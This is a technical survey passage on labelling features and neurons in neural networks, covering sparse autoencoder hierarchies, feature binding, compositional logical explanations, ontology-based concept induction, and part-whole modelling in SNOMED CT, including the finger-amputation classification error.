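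The direction of a link also doesn't show which feature is the kind and which is the property. In this collection "tabby" is a child of "cat", so the property is the child. But in a collection where every panther is black and many other things are too, "panther" would be a child of "black", and the property would be the parent. "Black" implies that something is black, but not what kind of thing it is. Its natural parent would be a feature for things in general, which the study's rule against parents with too many children would probably remove as noise.

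### Better evidence for a parent

Cao and colleagues show that co-activation can link even unrelated concepts. In one of their autoencoders for the language model GPT-2, a feature for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", was active whenever a feature for political words, such as "Republican" and "Democrat", was active. The time feature was only weakly active then, but any activation above zero counted. Another feature fired on about 20% of all tokens, had no clear meaning, and looked like the parent of almost every other feature.

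They therefore add a second condition. They train a linear classifier to recognize the tokens on which the child is active, treat its direction as the "true" child concept, and require the directions of both parent and child to align with it. The political feature fails this condition as a child of the time feature. Their Tree SAE also builds parent-child links into training, so a child can fire only when its assigned parent does. It produced substantially more pairs that met both conditions than the other autoencoders they tried, although some pairs still failed and many features were never active.

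The second condition removes unrelated pairs, but it probably can't separate parts from kinds. The classifier's direction is a concept vector, so it contains whatever the examples share. If a cat adds c to the activations, a Siamese adds c + s and a visible paw adds c + p. If few of the background examples contain cats, both classifiers would learn a direction that contains c, and "cat" would align equally well with each. If c, s and p are perpendicular and equal in length, the cosine similarity with c is 0.71 in both cases.

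Zhang and colleagues tried to test meaning more directly. For each feature in their autoencoders, they looked for the smallest other feature that contained at least 70% of its tokens, which they call the upper one. They then wrote a verbal rule for each feature in a sample of these pairs and tested the rules on new tokens. A pair passed if the upper rule accepted the lower feature's tokens and the lower rule rejected the upper feature's remaining tokens. As a control, they replaced the upper feature with another that fired equally often:

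| How often the upper feature fires | Pairs tested | Pairs that passed | Controls that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| on under 1% of tokens | 40 | 70% | 0% |
| on 1–10% of tokens | 37 | 32% | 0% |
| on over 10% of tokens | 37 | 3% | 0% |

How often the parent feature fires matters. 87% of the lower features were under a parent that fired on more than 10% of tokens, so most of the apparent hierarchy is uninformative by this test.

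The good pairs are evidence of structure, since none of the controls passed. Zhang and colleagues describe the lower concept in these pairs as a kind of the upper one, as with Reuters and CNN under news media. But the test compares sets of tokens, and "racket" would fit a rule such as "words to do with tennis" as well as "doubles" would, though only doubles is a kind of tennis. Seventy percent is therefore better read as the share of sensible narrower concepts than of true subkinds.

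### The case for one broad relation

Perhaps a hierarchy of features doesn't need to distinguish these relations. "More specific than" describes only what the activations show. It also suits the uses that Grandien and colleagues have in mind. Someone searching a dictionary of 6,144 features for tennis would want to find rackets and serves, and someone suppressing the concept of tennis in a network would probably want to suppress those too. The network itself may not represent kinds and parts differently, in which case people would be adding the distinction by using separate relations.

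These are good reasons to store the broad relation, as long as nobody reads it as "is a kind of". A researcher who did so could mistakenly count the egg among three kinds of chicken that the network distinguishes. Peng and colleagues extracted 114,762 parent–child pairs from one large dictionary, including a chain from "Music" to "Jazz" to "John Coltrane". Each link leads to a narrower topic, but although jazz is a kind of music, Coltrane was a man who played it.

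Even the broad relation is not always transitive when researchers define it by a threshold. Suppose 10 pictures show a paw, all 10 are among the 100 that activate "cat", and 90 of those 100 also activate "pet". Both links meet a 90% threshold, but the 10 paw pictures could be the 10 that don't activate "pet".

A sensible compromise is to store "more specific than" for every pair and add a more exact relation only where someone has checked it. The "every … is a …" test is enough to show that an egg is not a kind of chicken. For doubtful cases, ontologists have stricter tests, such as those in OntoClean.

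### "Red triangle", or "red" and "triangle"

Absorption involves nested concepts, but the sparsity penalty that causes it also affects independent properties. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary could have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, or nine, one for each combination. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-feature dictionary because it needs only one active feature for a blue square, while the six-feature dictionary needs two.

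However, combinations take up more entries. Broden's 11 colours and 584 objects would need 595 entries as separate features, but 6,424 as colour-object pairs. Larger dictionaries should therefore contain more combinations.

A feature labelled "red triangle" might mean that the network has a special representation for red triangles. Or the network might represent red and triangles separately, as in Leask and colleagues' example, and the autoencoder might have combined them to use one active feature instead of two. In the second case, the label describes the feature correctly but not the network's own representation. A researcher could also mistake nine such features for nine discoveries when the network has only six relevant directions.

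To test whether real features are combinations of other features, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of a first, which had learned 49,152 features from GPT-2. The second was trained to reconstruct each direction from a dictionary of 2,304 features, using about four at a time. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into features for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E.

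Scientist and famous person are things Einstein was, and the capital E is a property of his name, so none of these is a part of him.

They do carry information as ingredients of the representation, though. Given only descriptions of the ingredients, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The rest could be noise, or it could be whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The experiment shows that many features can be partly decomposed, but not that the ingredients fully account for "Einstein".

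Leask and colleagues conclude that probably no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features. Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They imagine someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". That one word is enough until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which would take something like "sidewalktree" plus "no sidewalk". With enough variety in what the person sees, separate words are better. Peng and colleagues prove that, if each input uses only a few of the network's basic features and every such combination occurs, any exact dictionary with fewer entries than a dictionary of those basic features will sometimes need at least twice as many active features.

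They also found that about 70% of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. This is good evidence that many features are stable across dictionary sizes, though a match required a cosine similarity of only 0.7. The two papers studied different models, and Peng and colleagues allowed more active features in larger dictionaries, so both papers' findings could be correct for the cases they studied.

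Separating concepts requires varied data. In the version of the Elements drawings where red and triangle always occur together, no dictionary could separate them. Photographs are more varied, but some combinations may still be too rare to affect training.

Newer methods are designed to discourage combinations. *C2R* (2026) reports less absorption and fewer combinations in autoencoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. It measures combinations by how similar each feature's direction is to its nearest neighbour. This works for "red triangle" and "red square", which share the red direction and would have a cosine similarity of 0.5 if the individual directions were perpendicular. But "Siamese" and "tabby cat" could share the cat direction in the same way, so the score can't distinguish features that repeat a property from features that belong to the same kind.

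Researchers can also leave the features separate and look at where two are active together. Zhang and colleagues did this for 120 pairs of features that fired together unusually often. For 31% of the pairs, a short rule described the tokens where both features were active well, even though there was almost never a single feature for those tokens. For instance, a feature for names from the ancient world and a feature for words for outdated things were both active on words such as "ancient" and "fossil". A vocabulary can therefore express some combinations without an entry for each.

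### Which thing is red?

A serious drawback of separate features is that they show which properties are present but not which object has each one. Suppose one picture shows a red triangle and a blue square, and another shows a blue triangle and a red square. The same features, "red", "blue", "triangle" and "square", are active for both pictures.

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) make the same point in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*. If a network represents a scene by adding up vectors, a duck perched on a capybara has the same representation as a capybara perched on a duck.

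Features for combinations seem to solve this, since "red triangle" and "blue triangle" are different entries. They can't, though, if the network has only stored the sum. With r and b for the colours and t and s for the shapes:

(r + t) + (b + s) = (b + t) + (r + s)

An autoencoder can reconstruct these activations equally well with features for "red triangle" and "blue square" or with features for "blue triangle" and "red square". Both options use two active features, so the "red triangle" feature might fire when the only triangle in the picture is blue.

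A network therefore needs some way to record which property belongs to which object. Psychologists and neuroscientists call this the binding problem. One solution that Wattenberg and Viégas describe is to transform the vectors for each object differently before adding them. With matrices A and B for the first and second objects, the two pictures become

A(r + t) + B(b + s) and A(b + t) + B(r + s)

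The directions Ar and Br are different, so the network can detect red in the first object by checking Ar. But an autoencoder would then learn two features for red, Ar and Br. Wattenberg and Viégas call these "echo" features and warn that they could greatly inflate the number of concepts in a dictionary.

Labelling both features "red" and counting them as two concepts would count red twice. Deleting one as a duplicate would also be a mistake, because the difference between them is how the network represents which object is red. Better labels would be "red, first object" and "red, second object". Wattenberg and Viégas say it is an open question whether real networks work this way.

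More recent studies suggest that networks bind properties to objects in several ways, and sometimes do so incorrectly. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) compared how similarly vision-language models represent objects that share a colour, a shape, both or neither. The similarities correlated more strongly with the pattern expected if each property has its own code (0.93) than with the pattern expected if each combination does (0.63). The paper attributes the models' binding errors to interference between these overlapping codes.

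*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a mechanism in language models that relies on order. If a text lists the fruit in boxes A, B and C, the model can find the colour of the fruit in box B by matching the second box with the second fruit. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) found that models trained on images as well as text tend to store an object's colour more directly than models trained only on text. A simple classifier could more easily read the colour from their activations at the word for the object.

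Some of this information can be found only by considering two places in an image together. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) found that large image models encode whether two patches belong to the same object. In principle, this is enough to work out that a red patch and a triangular patch show the same object. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) points out that earlier reports of CLIP's failure to bind properties relied mainly on linear classifiers. The 2025 study used quadratic classifiers, which can combine the activations of two patches.

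An ordinary sparse autoencoder processes one list of activations at a time. It could have good features for "red" and "triangle" but none for the fact that the triangle is red, even if the network represents that fact. A feature labeled "red AND triangle" wouldn't capture it either, because the label is also true of a picture where the triangle is blue and something else is red.

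## Labels composed by logic or drawn from an ontology

If a unit responds only to black legs, neither "black" nor "leg" alone describes it well. Some researchers therefore join labels with logical operators, as in "leg AND black". Others take labels from an ontology and search for a logical description that fits the network's responses.

### Joining labels with AND, OR and NOT

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended Network Dissection from single labels to formulas. They kept its masks and its score, intersection over union (IoU), and added a search:

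1. Score every label against the unit's mask and keep the ten best.
2. Join each of these to every other label with AND, OR or AND NOT, and score the results.
3. Keep the ten best formulas and repeat until they reach a maximum length.

Beam search is a shortcut that avoids scoring every formula, which would take too long because the 1,105 labels for scenes, objects, parts and colours allow about 12 billion formulas of three labels.

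Mu and Andreas studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognize scenes. The average IoU rose from 0.059 for single labels to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten labels. Some of this gain is automatic, since shorter formulas can still be chosen and the same images are used to choose and score them. But some formulas are clearly better descriptions. Unit 106 had the single label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-label formula, which includes pitches, courts and baseball fields, raises the IoU to 0.17. The unit responds to sports fields in general, so "bullring" was the wrong label.

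Joining labels with AND also avoids the size limit that kept "black" from passing in Network Dissection. For the hypothetical unit whose 900 pixels all lie on a black cat's leg, the best single label, "leg", scored 0.30. If 1,200 of the dataset's leg pixels are black, "leg AND black" scores 900 / 1,200, or 0.75.

The preference for small labels still causes errors. The other invented unit responded to anything black, including pianos and tyres, and had only 300 of its 900 pixels on legs. "Leg AND black" scores 300 / (900 + 1,200 − 300), or 0.17, while "black" scores only 0.015. The winning label now includes the right property but wrongly limits it to legs. A longer formula might be "(leg OR piano OR tyre) AND black", and a careful reader could guess from it that the objects don't matter.

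Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 88 had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. In 28 of these, the words in the label had no obvious connection but the pictures did. For example, a unit labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails. Rails are parts of these objects, and "vertical" is a property of the rails. The dataset's vocabulary has no label for either, so the formula lists three whole objects.

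Another ten units had formulas that exclude something, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The unit with this formula contributes strongly to the prediction "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas made the water in a picture blue, several networks changed their prediction to "grotto". The edit changed the colour and kept the water, so it is better evidence than IoU that the colour matters. However, it shows an effect on the prediction, not on this unit in particular.

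### Which object is white?

Beam search can miss the best formula because it may discard the formula's start before reaching its end. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents a search that always finds the highest-scoring formula of a given length. With Broden's overlapping labels, beam search returned a different formula for 9% of units in a ResNet, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet.

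For the affected ResNet units, the best formulas scored only slightly higher on average than those found by beam search (0.077 against 0.073), but their meanings can differ. For one unit, beam search found "(table OR sink) AND white", which covers white tables and white sinks. The best formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", which covers white tables and sinks of any colour. Their scores were 0.036 and 0.040. The second formula is certain to have the higher score, but a difference of 0.004 is weak evidence about whether the unit responds only to white sinks.

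Other formulas have exactly the same score. "(Ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" covers the same pixels as "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", because no picture in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room. Only the first formula implies that the unit would ignore a ball pit in a dining room. La Rosa and Gilpin call that part of the explanation "unverified" and prefer the second formula.

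### An open vocabulary and its mismatches

Both studies could use only labels that people had already marked in pictures. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaced the human marks with a segmentation model, which takes any list of words and assigns one of them to each pixel. It also searched for formulas in five ranges of activation instead of only the strongest 0.5%. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) introduced this method.

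For a network trained on scenes, the results were about as good as with human marks. In the highest range, the average IoU was 0.079, compared with 0.070.

The segmentation model can choose only one word per pixel from a list. If the list contains both "animal" and "cat", its choice for a cat depends on biases from its training. La Rosa and Gilpin therefore recommend separate lists, with no two words in the same list that could describe the same thing. For a network that classifies birds, they used one list for each of the following:

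- species
- colours of birds and backgrounds
- shapes of whole birds
- parts, such as "bird's wing"
- coloured parts, such as "blue bird's wing"
- shapes of parts, such as "curved bird's bill"
- patterns on parts, such as "solid bird's breast"

They describe these lists as levels of granularity, but the lists also largely separate parts from properties. One pixel can be labeled "bird's wing" in one list and "blue bird" in another. The lists don't record that a "blue bird's wing" is a kind of "bird's wing". "Blue bird's wing" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a bird's blue wing or the wing of a blue bird. If the segmentation model marks the wrong one, the mistake carries over into the unit's label.

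Switching from human to machine marks also changed many explanations. In the highest range, the two versions shared only 56% of their labels for the scene network. One unit was labelled "CD player" with human marks and "video player" with machine marks, although both labels probably refer to the same sort of device.

To find out how often the disagreement was only about names, La Rosa and Gilpin looked up each concept in WordNet, a database of English words linked by relations such as "is a kind of", and searched for a broader kind that covered both labels. They rejected very general ones, such as "object", "attribute" and "part". They then replaced the narrower labels with the broader one, made new masks and looked for further matches. After three rounds, the number of concepts had fallen from 150 to 101.

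This explained surprisingly little:

| Type of mismatch | Share of all concepts |
|---|---|
| WordNet supplied a shared broader kind | 4% |
| the concepts appeared together in over 75% of the relevant pictures | 8% |
| they appeared together in over 50% | 17% |
| they appeared together less often or never | 19% |

The procedure could not even group "cushion" with "pillow" using WordNet. The group with the most overlap includes "traffic light" and "road", which are not kinds of the same thing in any useful sense. WordNet contains some part–whole links, but the procedure followed only the links between kinds.

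### Learning a description from examples

Concept induction uses an ontology to find the label in the first place. It is a form of machine learning that takes examples and background knowledge and produces a class expression, which is a logical description of a set of things. To label a neuron, researchers usually proceed as follows:

1. Find the inputs that activate the neuron strongly, for example at 80% or more of its maximum, and those that activate it weakly, at 20% or less. Ignore the rest.
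2. Describe each input in an ontology, which may also contain background facts such as "every skyscraper is a building".
3. Have a program search for a class expression that is true of the strong examples and false of the weak ones.
4. Test whether new inputs that fit the expression activate the neuron more than other inputs do, using a Mann–Whitney test, which compares how the two groups rank.

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, applied this to 64 neurons near the output of an image network trained on ten types of scene. They described each picture by the objects that annotators had marked in it, and matched the object names to a hierarchy of concepts from Wikipedia. A program called ECII scored each expression by its coverage:

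coverage = (strong examples that fit + weak examples that don't) / all examples

If an expression fits 45 of 50 strong examples and excludes 180 of 200 weak ones, its coverage is (45 + 180) / 250, or 0.9.

The researchers then collected up to 100 pictures for each label from Google Images. They confirmed a label if at least 80% of the test pictures activated the neuron. Of the 64 neurons, 32 passed, and 29 of those also passed the statistical test on a separate set of pictures.

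That bar is lower than it sounds, because the published medians suggest that any activation above zero counted as a response. For 18 of the 32 confirmed neurons, more than half of the pictures for other labels also activated the neuron. The "fence" neuron responded to 99% of the fence pictures but also to 78% of the others. The "crosswalk" neuron was much more selective, responding to 81% of the crosswalk pictures and 23% of the others.

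Das and Hitzler (2026), in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, used the method on sound. They trained one network to recognize music genres and another to recognize instruments, and studied the 32 neurons in each network's last hidden layer. They tagged three-second clips based on measurements of the audio. For instance, a clip was tagged "Loud" if its average energy was in the top quarter and "Soft" if it was in the bottom quarter. The ontology was flat, with clips and tags but no hierarchy or other relations.

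The program DL-Learner produced expressions such as "Bright and not Rich". Of the 32 neurons, seven passed both tests for genres and nine passed both for instruments. The first test required only half of the matching clips to activate the neuron strongly, and there were just ten clips per neuron.

In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) start from properties instead of objects. They point out that earlier applications to images could identify which objects a neuron responds to but not which visual properties. They cut 20-by-20-pixel patches from pictures of crops, weeds and flowers, most of which showed little of the plant to be classified. They then measured the edges, textures and other properties of each patch and sorted the values into intervals.

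The researchers tested 48,013 pairs of a neuron and a family of measurements on pictures they had set aside, and 13,164 (27.4%) passed. Only about 2,400 would reach statistical significance by chance, and pairs also needed at least a medium effect to pass. The average pass rate was 40% in the middle layers and 12% in the deepest ones. Edge measurements had the highest pass rate of any family, at 64.5%, but the researchers tested them only in the middle layers, where most families did best.

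### A leg and something black, or a black leg

Class expressions are written in description logic, a family of formal languages for ontologies. Medical terminologies such as SNOMED CT use it too. The sign ⊓ means "and", and ∃contains.Leg describes anything that contains at least one leg. Compare these two expressions:

> Image ⊓ ∃contains.Leg ⊓ ∃contains.Black
>
> Image ⊓ ∃contains.(Leg ⊓ ∃hasColour.BlackColour)

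The first describes pictures that contain a leg and something black, and the second describes pictures that contain a black leg. A white cat beside a black piano fits only the first, while a black cat with a visible leg fits both. The difference comes from the brackets, which require the same thing to be both a leg and black.

To say whose leg it is, the expression needs a link for parts as well:

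> Image ⊓ ∃contains.(Cat ⊓ ∃hasPart.(Leg ⊓ ∃hasColour.BlackColour))

The logic can express all of this, and DL-Learner can search for expressions with such links. ECII is faster but searches a narrower range of expressions, as Dalal and colleagues note. In practice, the ontologies are the main obstacle, because a program can't find an expression for "black leg" if the ontology has no link between legs and colours.

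| Method | What AND joins | Can it describe a leg that is black? | Relations in the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and Andreas | labels on one pixel | approximately | none |
| La Rosa and Gilpin, open vocabulary | labels on one pixel | approximately, or with a ready-made phrase | none, though they used WordNet's kinds afterwards |
| Sen Sarma and colleagues | objects in one picture | no | kinds |
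| Das and Hitzler | properties of one clip | no equivalent for part of a clip | none |
| Dalal and colleagues | measurements of one patch | no, only properties of the whole patch | patch to value, and kinds of value |

The methods without an ontology come closest to linking a property to the part that has it. "Leg AND black" is true of a pixel only if it is on a leg and black. A leg's colour is spread over its surface, so both labels applying to the same pixel is nearly the same as the leg being black there. This doesn't work for properties of the leg as a whole, such as being bent, because no single pixel is bent.

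Pixel formulas also use AND for several different relations. Four units in Mu and Andreas's network had the label "pillow OR (bed AND bedroom)", where AND means that the bed is in a bedroom. In "leg AND cat" it would mean that the leg is part of a cat, and in "leg AND black" that the leg has a black surface. The formula has the same form in each case, so a reader can tell the relations apart only by knowing what the words mean.

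The audio tags don't have this problem, because every tag describes the same clip. If a clip is tagged "Soft" and "Melodic", it is clear what is soft. A flat list of properties is enough when they all belong to the same thing.

Dalal and colleagues explicitly link each patch to its measured values, so their ontology separates a property from its bearer. The only bearer is the patch, however, so the ontology can describe a patch with a certain texture, but not a leaf with that texture in front of smooth soil.

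### Does an ontology remove misattribution?

Coverage alone, like IoU, can't distinguish between descriptions that fit the same examples. If the strong examples all show black cats with visible legs and the weak ones show no cats, legs or black things, "contains a cat", "contains a leg" and "contains a black leg" all score 1. An ontology can show which of these descriptions imply others, but not which one the neuron responds to.

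More background knowledge can make the problem worse. Suppose someone adds the rules that every cat has a leg as a part and that a picture contains the parts of whatever it contains. "Contains a leg" is then true of every picture of a cat, including those where a sofa hides the cat's legs, so those pictures can no longer help separate "cat" from "leg". To keep such concepts separable, an ontology needs to distinguish the parts a thing has from the parts a picture shows.

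New pictures help test a neuron's label only if they separate overlapping concepts. Sen Sarma and colleagues tested the label "snowy mountain" by comparing responses to pictures of snowy mountains with responses to pictures for other labels, such as sinks and skyscrapers. A neuron that responded to snow, to mountains or to large white areas could pass this test. Pictures of bare mountains and snowy streets would be more informative.

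An ontology with the right links could help a researcher choose such pictures. If it records that "snowy" is a property and "mountain" is a kind of thing, a program can use it to suggest mountains without snow and other things with snow. None of these studies used an ontology this way.

A hierarchy of kinds is useful for tidying names, as with the CD player and the video player. It can also let a search find "vehicle" when a neuron responds to cars, buses and lorries. But there is little evidence so far that it produces more accurate labels. Das and Hitzler compare the share of neurons that passed in several studies: 30% and 45% for images, 36% for text with concepts based on WordNet, and 22% and 28% for their flat audio tags. They suggest that a richer ontology might allow more expressive labels, which may well be true. But the studies used different networks, data and thresholds, so the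 percentages don't show whether the ontology made a difference. Labelling the same network with and without the hierarchy would be a fairer test.

### Neurons that answer to several labels

Mu and Andreas judged that 31% of the units they inspected were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated concepts. A formula with OR describes such a unit better than any single word does.

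Mu and Andreas also found that longer formulas made the units look more different from one another. Only 42% of the single labels belonged to just one unit, compared with 97% of formulas of up to three labels and all formulas of up to ten. They take this as evidence of significant specialization. But with billions of formulas available, two units that do almost the same thing are unlikely to get exactly the same one. "Sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and "sink OR toilet OR countertop" count as two concepts, though both probably describe units for bathroom fixtures. Counting different formulas could therefore exaggerate how many concepts a layer has learned.

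In their open-vocabulary study, La Rosa and Gilpin searched different lists separately for the best formula. For one neuron in the bird network, one set of lists produced a formula about species and colours, and another produced a formula about parts. They say that this gives a more complete picture of what the neuron has learned, and it does show more than a single formula of three labels could. But if a neuron responds to blue wings, "blue bird" and "bird's wing" each describe part of the same response, and reporting them as separate abilities would count that response twice.

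In the image study by Sen Sarma and colleagues, six neurons share the label "snowy mountain", and the 32 confirmed neurons have only 24 different labels. Nine neurons have labels with two concepts, such as "pillow, ceiling fan" and "snow, mountain". The comma doesn't show whether the neuron needs both concepts to be present or responds to either, and the researchers don't discuss the difference. The "snow, mountain" neuron could be a seventh that responds to snowy mountains, or it could respond to any snow and any mountain.

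Dalal and colleagues say more explicitly that their results describe pairs of neurons and measurement families, and that one neuron may pass the tests for several families. They tested each selected neuron against seven families on average, so the 13,164 successful pairs may involve far fewer neurons. Some families also measure similar things. A neuron that responds to fine stripes could pass the tests for both edges and Gabor filters, which detect texture at particular scales and angles, and would then be counted twice.

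## Medical and biological terminologies: injury to a finger, amputation of a finger

The ontologies in the neuron-labelling studies had no links between parts and wholes. Medicine needs them because most diseases and operations affect a particular part of the body. SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for health care, had about 370,000 entries by 2007. Its editors have had to decide what a computer should conclude about a hand when one of its fingers is injured or amputated.

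A doctor who searches a hospital's records for hand injuries should find patients who have cut a finger. If she searches for hand amputations, the results should leave out patients who have lost only a finger. A program that relies only on the fact that a finger is part of a hand can't get both searches right.

Seyed, Rector and colleagues, in *Representation of Part-Whole Relationships in SNOMED CT*, say that a fault in a part usually counts as a fault in the whole. A fault in a car's battery is also a fault in its ignition system and in the car. Likewise, heart disease includes disease of the valves, and repairing a retina is an eye operation. The exceptions are claims about a whole organ. Amputating a finger is an operation on the hand but not an amputation of the hand. "Pancarditis" means inflammation throughout the heart, so inflammation of the heart muscle alone is not pancarditis.

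Medical language seldom marks this difference. "Operation on hand" and "amputation of hand" are phrased alike. Readers use their medical knowledge to interpret them, but someone has to write the difference down for a computer.

### Three entries for every body part

SNOMED CT's developers wrote its definitions in EL, a simple description logic. In EL, appendicitis is an inflammation whose location is an appendix:

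Appendicitis ≡ Inflammation ⊓ ∃has-location.Appendix

A program called a reasoner then classifies the entries by working out from their definitions which ones are kinds of which others. EL is simple enough to make this fast, but it can't express that parthood is transitive. Given that fingers are parts of hands and hands are parts of upper limbs, an EL reasoner can't infer that fingers are parts of upper limbs.

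"Is a kind of" is transitive in any description logic, however, and SNOMED CT uses it to imitate parthood. As Suntisrivaraporn, Baader and colleagues explain in *Replacing SEP-Triplets in SNOMED CT using Tractable Description Logic Operators* (2007), the method gives each body part three entries, known as a structure–entire–part triple:

| Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|
| entire hand | whole hands |
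| hand part | anything that is a proper part of a hand, such as a finger |
| hand structure | both of the above |

To record that fingers are parts of hands, an editor makes "finger structure" a kind of "hand part". This produces a chain in which every arrow means "is a kind of":

entire finger → finger structure → hand part → hand structure → upper limb part

"Upper limb part" also has a part-of link to the entire upper limb, so the reasoner can now infer that every finger is part of an upper limb.

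"Every finger is a hand structure" is true if "hand structure" means "a hand or any part of one". The logic is sound, but the names make the sentence easy to misread as confusing parts with kinds, the mistake that the "every … is a …" test should catch.

An editor can then control what passes from part to whole by choosing the right entry as the location:

- An injury to the hand is an injury whose location is a *hand structure*. A finger structure is a kind of hand structure, so an injury to a finger is an injury to the hand.
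- An amputation of the hand is an amputation whose location is an *entire hand*. An entire finger is not an entire hand, so an amputation of a finger is not an amputation of the hand.

According to *Anatomical Concept Model*, a SNOMED International guidance page for editors, the site of a disorder or procedure will usually be the structure entry, because a liver disorder, for example, need not affect the entire liver. This default is sensible but gives the wrong result for amputations.

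### How finger amputations became hand amputations

This error occurred in a published release of SNOMED CT. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn (2008), in *Debugging Snomed ct Using Axiom Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+*, found that the January 2005 release classified "amputation of finger" as a kind of "amputation of hand". They traced this to incorrect use of the triples, which they illustrate with a simplified version:

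AmputationOfFinger ≡ Amputation ⊓ ∃site.FingerStructure

AmputationOfHand ≡ Amputation ⊓ ∃site.HandStructure

The reasoner's conclusion follows from these definitions, under which "amputation of hand" covers the removal of a hand or any part of one, including a finger. The problem is the entry's name, which is narrower than its definition.

Finding the cause by hand would have been slow, because the release contained 379,704 axioms, or logical statements, which implied more than five million "is a kind of" relationships. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn first tried removing one axiom at a time to see whether the conclusion still followed, but the program had not finished after 24 hours. A search that repeatedly halved the set took 26 minutes. They then discarded every axiom that could not affect finger amputations, which left 57, and found the six responsible in another half a second.

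The method can explain a suspicious conclusion only after someone has noticed it. In the simplified version, the proof that a finger injury is a hand injury has the same form as the proof that a finger amputation is a hand amputation. Each proof uses four axioms, two of which they share. Only someone who knows what "injury" and "amputation" mean can see that the first conclusion is right and the second is wrong.

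Suntisrivaraporn and colleagues also found that most of the triples lacked the part entry and its link to the entire entry. In some cases, it was unclear whether an "is a kind of" link meant that one thing was a kind of another or a part of it.

### Two location relations instead of three entries

In 2007, Suntisrivaraporn and colleagues proposed giving each body part a single entry and recording parthood directly. They used EL+, an extension of EL that allows rules about chains of relations. Three of their rules do most of the work:

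1. proper-part-of ∘ proper-part-of ⊑ proper-part-of
2. has-location ∘ proper-part-of ⊑ has-location
3. has-exact-location ⊑ has-location

The first rule makes proper parthood transitive. Under the second, anything located in a part is also located in the whole. Under the third, an exact location is also a location. No rule passes an exact location from a part to the whole.

Injuries use the first location relation and amputations use the second:

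InjuryToHand ≡ Injury ⊓ ∃has-location.Hand

AmputationOfHand ≡ Amputation ⊓ ∃has-exact-location.Hand

The exact location of a finger amputation is the finger. The finger is therefore also a location of the amputation (by the third rule), and so is the hand (by the second). A search for operations anywhere on the hand will find the finger amputation, but a search for amputations of the hand will not.

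When the researchers applied this design to SNOMED CT's anatomy, the number of classes fell from 54,380 to 18,125. Their reasoner classified them about 47 times faster, in 18.99 seconds instead of 900.15.

The first class count is almost exactly three times the second. The researchers had to complete the unfinished triples before replacing them, so the first count probably comes from a version in which every body part had all three entries. If so, the saving for the actual release would be smaller. They also tested only the anatomy, not the diseases and procedures that use the two location relations. Speed soon mattered less, because by 2009 a reasoner could classify all of SNOMED CT in under a minute (Baader, Schulz and colleagues, *How should parthood relations be expressed in SNOMED CT?*, 2009).

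A better reason for the change is that it makes the editor's choice easier to see. "Has-exact-location" is harder to misread than the difference between "hand structure" and "entire hand". But an editor who defined both amputations with "has-location" would still produce the same wrong conclusion.

Compatibility with the old entries was another difficulty. Many definitions elsewhere in SNOMED CT refer to entries such as "hand part", so Baader and colleagues wanted to define these entries in the new system. They found that the reasoner could no longer conclude that a finger structure is a hand part unless they added another rule:

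part-of ∘ proper-part-of ⊑ proper-part-of

The rule is true, since any part of a proper part of the hand is a proper part of the hand. But together with the rule that proper parts are parts, it creates a cycle. OWL 2, the standard ontology language for the web, does not allow this cycle, but EL++, a further extension of EL, does.

Seyed and colleagues point out that explicit part links also make new rules possible. For example, if a finger is on the left, then anything it is part of is also on the left, provided that the larger part has a side. The rule applies to the hand but not to the whole body. It would be hard to express with triples, which have no general part-of relation.

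### Kidney tissue that is not part of the kidney

SNOMED CT still uses the triples in 2026 because they already let the reasoner classify disorders and procedures without part-of links, according to a teaching edition of SNOMED International's guidance based on the January 2026 editorial guide. SNOMED CT also contains some part-of links, but they are not in the definitions and don't affect classification. The editors have drafted better links, which still need review, and eventually want the links and the triples to match exactly.

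Some of the mismatches are deliberate. Perirenal tissue surrounds the kidney but is not part of it. The editors made it a kind of "kidney structure" so that an abscess there would count as a renal abscess. This helps a doctor looking for kidney abscesses, but "kidney structure" no longer covers only kidneys and their parts.

SNOMED International now describes this practice as a source of "undesirable variation and arbitrariness" and plans to remove such cases. If an entry needs to cover the surrounding tissue, its name should make this clear, as in "Structure of kidney and perirenal tissue". The 2007 design would not have allowed the practice, because it defines "kidney structure" as anything that is part of a kidney. Editors would have needed a separate rule for abscesses near the kidney.

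SNOMED CT treats a fold of tissue at the entrance to the larynx as part of the larynx, but one surface of the fold faces the hypopharynx, the part of the throat behind the larynx. Doctors class a tumour on that surface as a tumour of the hypopharynx, not the larynx. According to SNOMED International, SNOMED CT has no part-of link between the surface and the fold. If it had one, a rule that assigned a part's tumours to the whole would class this tumour as a tumour of the larynx.

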